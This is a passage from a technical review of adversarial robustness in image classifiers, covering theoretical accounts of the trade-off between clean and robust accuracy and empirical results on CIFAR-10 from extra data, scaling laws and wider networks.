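However, the artificial task would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with the values used above, the two closest inputs with different labels would be about 3.9 apart in the l-infinity norm, nearly 40 times the attack budget of 0.1. With 3,600 random features, any two inputs almost always differ greatly in at least one of them. Yet the theorem limits robust accuracy on new inputs to 19% at 99% clean accuracy. Large distances in a sample therefore do not rule out an unavoidable trade-off. They show only that a classifier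 could label the sampled inputs robustly, which it could do by memorising them.

The training results in the same paper are more informative. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on the training images, but only 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. The network had learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, even under attack, but much of this did not carry over to new images. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy was only 6.2 points.

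Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Under standard adversarial training on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, it raised both scores with TRADES, but with standard adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. So at least part of the usual loss is avoidable, although these tests used a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

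### Classifiers that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that classifiers can be both accurate and robust, because people recognise attacked images easily. He proposes that such classifiers are more complex than the ones we train, and uses two artificial tasks to show how this could happen.

In the first, each of n features is +1 or −1, and equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With n = 22,500, the sum of the features has a mean of 450 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 11,250, which is easily enough to reverse its sign.

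Here a simple fix exists. If the classifier first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, the attack has no effect, and robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy of 99.9%. Linear classifiers cannot round. Nakkiran proved that every one of them has substantial error under attack, and that there is a trade-off among those that simply add up a chosen set of features:

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

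The constant γ depends on the budget but not on the number of features. Using more features lowers clean error but gives the attacker more to change. A classifier that uses a single feature has 51% clean and 51% robust accuracy.

Rounding would not help in the task from Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacked input is an ordinary input of the other class and so contains no trace of the attack for a more complex classifier to remove. In Nakkiran's task, by contrast, a value such as 0.5 shows that the input was altered, because it never occurs in clean data.

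His second task shows that the extra complexity can be enormous. The input contains a string of random bits and one additional number that reveals the label. The true label is a function of the bits that takes time exponential in the number of bits to compute. An ordinary classifier reads the additional number and is always right. That number is small enough for an attacker to erase, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits. Nakkiran considers such a function unlikely in nature but suggests that a function merely too hard for networks of a certain size would have the same effect.

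Adversarially trained networks fit their training images well under attack, but this does not show that they are large enough to be robust on new images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that if a network of moderate size can classify clean data, a modest number of additional weights lets it memorise robust answers around the training points. A classifier that is robust everywhere may still need to be exponentially larger in the worst case.

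Direct evidence of such a limit is weaker. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) reports that teaching an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to match an ordinary network's predictions lowered both its clean and robust accuracy. It suggests that those predictions may be too difficult for a network of that size to match. But difficulty in training could produce the same result without any limit on what the network can represent.

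### Too few examples, even without noise

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues removed both causes. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, in a setting where the true rule is linear, the training labels contain no noise, and the attack never changes the correct answer. The predictors available to the training method therefore include one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Adversarial training can still raise clean error when there is too little data.

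Their example has three input values. The true rule is y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>, with weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input. This raises x<sub>1</sub> by 1 and lowers x<sub>3</sub> by 1, so the correct answer stays the same.

One example cannot determine three weights. The training method finds the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit the data, much as neural network training tends to reach simple solutions. With only the original example, the result is (0, 0, 1).

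Adversarial training adds the altered input (1, 1, 0), also with the correct answer 1. The first two weights must now add to 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits is (0.5, 0.5, 1). This predictor no longer changes its answer under attack, and its first weight has moved closer to the true value of 1. However, its second weight has moved from the correct value of 0 to 0.5.

The effect on clean error depends on how large each input value usually is. Suppose the input values are uncorrelated and the first two have average squares of 1 and 10. The original predictor's average squared error is 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1. After adversarial training, it rises to 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75. Fitting the extra example made the predictor worse on clean inputs, even though the example was correct.

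For any linear problem of this kind, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - L_{\text{adversarial}} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where L is clean error and Σ contains the average squares and products of the input values. The vector v is the part of the true weights that the additional examples reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The first term is a gain of 2.75 and the second a loss of 4.5, so clean error rises by 1.75. If both input values had an average squared size of 1, the loss term would be zero and adversarial training would reduce clean error from 1 to 0.5. With enough varied examples to determine all the weights, w is zero and the loss also disappears.

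Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helped clean accuracy with very few images and hurt it with many. Both results could hold if the gap first grows and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues report that separate work published in 2020 proved this pattern occurs in a simple model when the attack is weak. In the same model, an attack strong enough to change the true answer causes a trade-off that no amount of data removes.

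### Robust self-training

In the linear example, the adversarially trained predictor moved too far from the ordinary one in a direction that matters for clean inputs. Robust self-training uses unlabelled images to limit this shift. It trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label the unlabelled ones. It then adversarially trains a new network on both sets, so that the new network learns to match the ordinary network's answers, even under attack.

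In the linear case, the method is restricted to predictors that fit the labelled data and whose answers the attack cannot change. Among these, it selects the one whose predictions on typical unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. For the example, it minimises 1 × θ<sub>1</sub>² + 10 × θ<sub>2</sub>² while keeping θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> = 1. This puts most of the weight on θ<sub>1</sub>, where a departure from the ordinary predictor adds less to the sum.

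| Predictor | Weights | Change in answer under attack | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| True rule | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has higher clean error than the ordinary predictor, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes that there is enough unlabelled data to know Σ exactly and that the attack leaves the true answer unchanged.

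They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images, using a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, standard adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
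| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised clean and robust accuracy with both forms of adversarial training. Clean accuracy remained below that of an ordinary network, though the linear theorem might suggest it would catch up. The fair comparison is with ordinary self-training, which used the same images and reached 96.4%. Standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points with the unlabelled images and by 7.9 points without them. Of the two robust self-training results, the one with higher clean accuracy had lower robust accuracy.

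The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. For rotations and small image shifts, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on a smaller network from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* leaves open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the trade-off completely.

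### A different definition of robust error

In all the arguments so far, an attack succeeds when the classifier predicts something other than the original label. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this convention can by itself create the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for an image x. For a blurry picture it might be 60% cat and 40% dog. Let q(y|x) be the probabilities that the network gives. The usual robust error, in the form that Pang and colleagues analyse, is

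$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x),\, q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where B(x) is the set of permitted alterations and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It compares the network's answer on the altered image with the true probabilities for the original. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 60% for x and 80% for a nearby image x′. A network that gives the true probabilities everywhere would answer 80% on x′ and receive a penalty for not answering 60%. To reduce that penalty, training flattens the network's probabilities, which makes them less accurate.

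Their alternative, called SCORE for self-consistent robust error, compares both at the altered image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x'),\, q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Under this definition, a network that gives the true probabilities everywhere has zero robust error as well as the lowest possible clean error, so the two goals no longer conflict.

How much this matters depends on how far the true probabilities change within the budget. If D obeys the usual rules for a distance, Pang and colleagues proved that

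$$|R_{\text{usual}} - K| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + K$$

where K is the average over images of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. In a one-dimensional example where they knew K to be about 0.12, both errors fell until the usual error reached K. After that, the usual error continued to fall while SCORE rose. They suggest that something similar contributes to robust overfitting, but they do not consider the explanation conclusive.

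If no permitted alteration changes the true label probabilities, K is zero, the two definitions are the same, and the redefinition explains none of the observed trade-off. This limits what the redefinition can add to the reply from Yang and colleagues, because when classes are far apart relative to the budget, permitted alterations can change the true probabilities only slightly. Nobody can compute K for photographs, because their true label probabilities are unknown.

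In the task from Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak features point overwhelmingly to the other label. SCORE's new definition therefore treats that label as the right answer, and the averaging classifier no longer counts as vulnerable. This is reasonable if the attack has really turned the input into a member of the other class, but it is the wrong standard for an altered photograph that people still recognise as a cat.

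SCORE also cannot be used directly for training, because that would require the true probabilities near each image. Pang and colleagues instead minimise the usual robust error using a squared distance, which their bounds support, instead of the customary measure. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-28-10 scores 1.3 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.3 points higher on robust accuracy than an earlier entry with the same architecture and number of synthetic images. The new training loss may have helped both scores a little, but the leaderboard still uses the original labels, so these results do not test the redefinition.

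### What happens as the budget grows

The size of the budget matters in every one of these arguments. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, asked how large it must be before adversarial training behaves differently from ordinary training. They proved their main result for linear regression with d independent, normally distributed input values, n training examples, noise of constant size and an l2 attack. The critical budget is of order

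$$\epsilon^* \sim \sqrt{d/n}$$

With 100 input values, this threshold is about 0.1 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for a million, ignoring constants. Well below it, the difference between the weights from ordinary and adversarial training is small compared with the random error from having limited data, while well above it the difference is larger than that error. If the number of input values also grows in proportion to the number of examples, adversarial training shrinks all the weights towards zero, and the predictor gives nearly the same answer for every input.

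More data lowers the critical budget, not because data does harm, but because it reduces random error, so a smaller effect of the attack becomes noticeable.

The trade-off does not go away with more data. For example, if the true rule for a single input value x is y = x and a predictor answers wx, an attacker who moves x by ε changes the answer by εw. Setting w slightly below 1 reduces that change but raises clean error. In *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) found such a trade-off with unlimited data and computing power in linear regression, in classifying two Gaussian clouds, and in a simplified neural network model.

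These results don't contradict the linear theorem by Raghunathan and colleagues, because the attacks are different. Here, moving x by ε changes the correct answer under the rule y = x, but the prediction is still scored against the old one. Raghunathan and colleagues allow only perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged.

For neural networks, Xing and colleagues estimate the critical budget as the largest budget at which the loss on attacked training images stays below an ordinary network's loss on clean test images. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 had a clean test loss of 0.1837 after ordinary training. Adversarial training at 0.5/255 gave a training loss of 0.1802, so the critical budget is about 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. They present this estimate as a diagnostic, not a recommended budget. It indicates that standard adversarial training is well outside the range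 where it resembles ordinary training, but it does not prove that a different method would have the same difficulty at 8/255.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study small perturbation budgets. They let a two-class classifier assign any region of the input space to either class, so the model class imposes no limit. They compare the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy to the Bayes classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy possible with full knowledge of the data distribution.

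Their measure of "geometric accuracy" is the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' regions for the same class. This is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that

$$d_H \le \begin{cases} K_1\sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners}\\ K_2\,\epsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth}\end{cases}$$

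where the constants depend on the data distribution, the norm and the number of dimensions. The theorem requires smoothly varying probability densities and a clear boundary, meaning that one class must become more likely than the other at a steady rate as one moves away from it.

Moving the decision boundary slightly away from the Bayes boundary reduces clean accuracy very little, because the two classes are almost equally likely there. If the boundary moves by a distance t, the loss of clean accuracy in a bounded region is roughly proportional to t². For a smooth boundary, the loss is of order ε², so halving a small perturbation budget ε would cut the maximum loss to about a quarter.

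This does not contradict the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and describe what happens as the budget becomes small. The earlier theorem applies only once the budget can reverse all the weak features. (Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier.)

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite data, which needs a number of examples that grows at least like (1/ε)<sup>3d/2</sup>. For CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, that is more than 10<sup>6,900</sup>, ignoring constants, so the finite-data guarantee cannot be applied to photographs in practice. The unlimited-data version avoids this requirement, but without values for its constants we cannot tell whether 8/255 counts as small.

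### Three claims about the cause

The claim that robustness reduces accuracy can be about the best possible classifier, limited data, or the model class and training method. Each of these tradeoffs has a different remedy.

| Claim | What would reduce the cost | Where it is proved |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible classifier faces a trade-off | A smaller budget or a different threat model | The reliable and weak features of Tsipras and colleagues |
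| Limited data causes the trade-off | More examples, or better use of unlabelled ones | The noiseless regression of Raghunathan and colleagues |
| The model class or training method causes it | A different network, training loss or optimisation method | Nakkiran's linear classifiers |

For photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, nobody has shown that the best possible classifier must give up clean accuracy to be robust. People can recognise attacked images, which is good evidence that a fairly accurate robust classifier exists but weaker evidence about the last few percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile details that people ignore. A robust classifier that doesn't use those details might match people and still be less accurate than an ordinary network.

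The evidence for limited data as the explanation is stronger. Adversarially trained networks do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, and adding unlabelled images to the training data improved both clean and robust accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and it stresses the amount of training data.

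The model and the training method also matter, since dropout raised both clean and robust accuracy on SVHN without any additional images. A network whose design suits the task may need fewer examples, so an improvement from a new design does not prove that the old one could not represent a robust classifier. Separating the effects of data and design would require varying them independently and checking whether the loss of clean accuracy levels off above zero. Even then, a remaining loss could come from a training method that fails to find the best classifier.

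## More data, larger networks and more computation

Between 2019 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 14 points, from 59.53% to 73.71%. The most robust model of 2024 also had about four points more clean accuracy than the most robust model of 2019. The newer models were larger and were trained on many more images with far more computation. All three changes also help ordinary classifiers, but theory suggests that extra data matters more for robustness.

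### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The centres are θ and −θ, and the Euclidean length of θ is √d, so a typical value in it has size 1. The noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d<sup>1/4</sup>. They proved that one labelled example is then enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. Learning a classifier that resists an l-infinity attack of fixed size ε takes a number of examples n that satisfies

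$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. The requirement grows roughly like √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. The unknown constants mean that these are not actual multiples of the data needed.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose d is 10,000, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, after reversing the sign of those with label −1. With a single example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus that noise, so it is mostly noise.

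On a clean new input, the noise in the weights hardly matters, because it multiplies unrelated noise in the input and the products mostly cancel out over 10,000 values. The useful parts add up to a score of about 10,000 in the right direction. An attacker prevents the cancellation by moving every value against the sign of its weight. A weight that is pure noise then helps the attacker as much as a useful weight of the same size. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the table uses ε = 0.4.

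| Training examples | Score on a clean input | Standard deviation of the score | Attacker's shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 16,300 | over 99.9% | about 1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 8,600 | over 99.9% | about 85% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 6,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Averaging more examples reduces the noise in each weight, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Clean accuracy was almost perfect from the start, so it has little room to improve.

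The lower limit on n applies to every learning method. After n examples, even an ideal learner has only a best guess of where the centres are. The attacker can subtract that guess from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have identical distributions, so the learner can do no better than chance. When n is small, the evidence is weak and every coordinate of the best guess is close to zero, so the attack fits within the budget. The attack depends only on the training examples, so the same alteration works against any classifier trained on them.

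Here enough data brings both clean and robust error below 1%, whereas in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, even someone who knows the whole distribution faces a trade-off between the two.

The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of classifier. When every input value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds the values, as in Nakkiran's first task, needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues added this rounding step to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, and those networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

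They also trained networks on subsets of three datasets and, for each subset size, kept the best result across several training budgets and network sizes. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on clean test images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Extra photographs and synthetic images

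Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the additional examples need no labels. In the same Gaussian model, a rough classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest. Its labels only have to be right noticeably more often than wrong, because averaging over many examples removes the effect of the errors. The total number of examples needed is only a constant factor larger than if all of them were labelled.

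For CIFAR-10, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" used 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. Most of that collection shows other things, so a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh, "none of these", picked the 50,000 best matches for each class. Anything close to a test image was left out. With these photographs added, a WideResNet-28-10 trained by robust self-training with TRADES reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the original TRADES model.

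The same photographs raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, which fits the theory that 50,000 images are nearly enough for ordinary training but far too few for robust training. Two common ways of varying the existing images more strongly gave essentially no improvement, although both raise clean accuracy in ordinary training.

SVHN comes with a large extra set of labeled training images, so Carmon and colleagues could also check how much accuracy drops when those labels are missing. The attack budget was 4/255.

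| SVHN training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% | 79.5% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves, but adding more brought diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, the first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of all 500,000.

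In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues combined larger networks with a smoother activation function and averaged the network's weights over training. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues, and then Gowal and colleagues, added synthetic images to the training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used images from better diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on 300 million synthetic images, some more than once.

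The table begins with the model from Rice and colleagues, who used standard adversarial training and stopped it before robust overfitting began. All accuracies come from RobustBench, so the attacks are comparable. R is the best known robust accuracy.

| Model | Network | Additional images | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34 | 53.42 | 62.6% |
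| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 | 66.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 | 72.3% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 | 72.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 | 74.5% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 | 75.8% |
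| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 78.7% |

The last model still had the highest best known robust accuracy on the leaderboard in April 2026.

Clean accuracy did not rise at every step. Training on the synthetic images of 2021 gave about the same robust accuracy as training on photographs, but clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The better generators of 2023 recovered that loss with half as many images, so the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

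The rows differ in several ways, so pairs of models from the same paper are more informative. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without the additional photographs. The photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. When both networks were trained with the photographs, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 1.6 points higher than the smaller WideResNet-28-10 on clean accuracy and 3.1 points higher on robust accuracy.

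The two 2021 papers tested three of the same networks, with different numbers of synthetic images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | 1 million synthetic (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 / 56.66 | 87.35 / 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 87.50 / 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 88.74 / 66.10 |

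Larger networks have higher clean and robust accuracy in each column, but the two don't rise in a fixed proportion. With 100 million images, the middle network has only 0.15 points more clean accuracy than the smallest, but 4.9 points more robust accuracy. The additional images seem to have raised mostly clean accuracy in the smallest network and mostly robust accuracy in the two larger ones, though differences between the two training methods may explain some of this.

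### How much of the gain comes from clean accuracy

From the model by Rice and colleagues to the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, clean accuracy rose by 8.34 points and robust accuracy by 20.29. The identity R = C × S divides the second figure into two parts. If clean accuracy had risen while stability stayed at its old value of 62.6%, robust accuracy would have gained

$$(93.68 - 85.34) \times 0.626 = 5.2 \text{ points}$$

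and the rise in stability, applied to the new clean accuracy, supplies the rest:

$$93.68 \times (0.787 - 0.626) = 15.1 \text{ points}$$

The split depends slightly on the order of the two steps. When stability is raised first, it accounts for 13.7 points of the gain and higher clean accuracy for 6.6. In either order, higher clean accuracy accounts for between a quarter and a third.

This split assumes that newly correct images stay correctly labelled under attack as often as the others. They are probably harder images and easier to flip, in which case they contributed less. If the newer model still correctly labels every image the older one did, the newly correct images could supply at most 8.3 of the 20.3 points. At least 12 points would then come from images that the older model labelled correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

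The better explanation for why clean and robust accuracy rise together is that the changes that helped these networks recognise new images also made their answers more stable. The fact that R cannot exceed C does not explain it, because R in the older model was 32 points below C, so C could rise by 8 points without R rising at all. The equation R = C × S explains more, but it does not determine stability (S), and most of the improvement was in S.

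Robust accuracy can improve without clean accuracy improving. WideResNet-82-8, the smaller of the two best-known models by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than the 2023 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues, but slightly lower clean accuracy (93.11% compared with 93.25%). One pair of models is not enough to establish how often this happens or which change was responsible.

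### A scaling law and its ceiling

That smaller model was a test of a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's performance from its size and its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law to WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They varied image quality by using different generators and running them for different numbers of steps. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, which ranged from 35.54 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best.

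With F for the FID, N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, one of their laws is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines clean and robust performance. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of training images grows. The third doesn't depend on either, though better synthetic images can lower it. A second fit estimates robust accuracy from the loss as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. Robust accuracy here is measured against 40 steps of PGD, which usually gives a figure about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

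The record run had 366 million weights and 500 million training images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695. That loss gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%, close to the 73.71% measured under AutoAttack.

| Case | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record run | 0.695 | 73.6% |
| Twice the weights and twice the images | 0.675 | 75.2% |
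| Same size, images with an FID of 0 | 0.638 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited size and number of images, FID of 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited size and number of images, FID of 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Doubling both the network and the data quadruples the computation and adds only about 1.5 points. Perfect synthetic images would add more than four points. The last row shows the predicted ceiling of about 90%.

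The law passed a test within the range of models that people can train. It implied that the 2023 model by Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it and had seen too few images. WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights and was trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older model. It also needs about a third as much computation to run.

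The ceiling is much less certain. It depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data, and on the conversion from loss to accuracy staying linear from 0.70, about the lowest loss any of these networks reached, down to 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated law that allows for overfitting to poor images. Its floor is 0.52, which converts to 87% accuracy. They fitted both laws without the runs that trained small networks on large sets of good images, because those networks did worse than the formula predicted. The floor could also be specific to WideResNets trained with TRADES, and a different design or training method might have a lower one.

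Computation is the more immediate limit. Each step of adversarial training here takes about as much computation as 27 passes of an image batch through the network, compared with three for ordinary training. The ten-step search for alterations accounts for 20 of the 27. The record run used about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations to train a network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. Ordinary training of a Llama language model with about 7 billion weights took only about 28 times as many, by the same paper's estimates.

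Adversarial training takes nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. This is a serious obstacle on web-scale image collections, where even ordinary training takes a lot of computation, unless a weaker attack that needs less computation is good enough. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. They conclude that further progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs rather than more scale alone.

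### Altered images that no longer show their label

To test whether the predicted ceiling was real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image, with no time limit, and marked their confidence as low or high. They later did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

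The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images they labelled, and GPT-4 scored 44%. If people would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because the alteration had apparently removed what the label described. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as with an attacked horse that looks like a dog. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

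The agreement between 90.46% and the law's 89.8% is less impressive than it looks, because only three people took part, all from the team, and the second law would put the ceiling at 87%. Some of their mistakes were also unrelated to the attack. Average accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean ones, which implies that people also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. Each person would therefore probably have made roughly 300 to 400 of their 950 or so mistakes without the attack. The 2,629 images include the 632 that the model misclassifies even when clean, and many of those are probably hard for people too.

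The 90.46% figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack searched for alterations that fool the network. An attack that could search for alterations that fool people might find many more of them. The set of invalid images is also specific to this model. Attacks on another network would make different images invalid, so removing these 727 from the benchmark for all models would not be a fair correction.

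Still, the study is good evidence that changes within a budget of 8/255 can alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. This weakens the assumption, behind much of the theory, that such small changes leave the true label the same. Yang and colleagues inferred from the large distances between classes that a perfectly robust classifier should be possible, but an altered picture of a horse can look like a dog without coming close to any dog picture in the dataset. In the terms used by Pang and colleagues, K, the change in the true label probabilities within the budget, is not zero for some images, so the usual definition of robust error penalises some correct answers.

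The same thing can happen during training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label stayed "horse". Learning such labels may cause some of the loss in clean accuracy, though Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Does a wider network help?

The scaling law counts only the total number of weights, but a network can gain weights by becoming deeper or wider. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tests the effect of width alone. Width is a good test of the common-cause explanation, because if everything that improves clean accuracy also improved stability, wider networks would have more of both.

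The networks were 34-layer WideResNets with 1, 5 and 10 times the basic number of channels, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 without additional images. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table shows results for standard adversarial training and for TRADES with its usual penalty weight of 6. Stability here is R/C, calculated from the paper's results.

| Width | TRADES, C / R | TRADES, S | Standard, C / R | Standard, S |
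|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 / 47.81 | 62.7% | 77.30 / 47.99 | 62.1% |
| 5 | 84.44 / 54.45 | 64.5% | 85.82 / 50.87 | 59.3% |
| 10 | 84.90 / 54.18 | 63.8% | 85.62 / 50.12 | 58.5% |

Clean accuracy rises by more than eight points from width 1 to width 5 with either method. Robust accuracy also rises, but by only 2.9 points under standard adversarial training, because stability falls. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 roughly quadruples the number of weights but does not improve robust accuracy.

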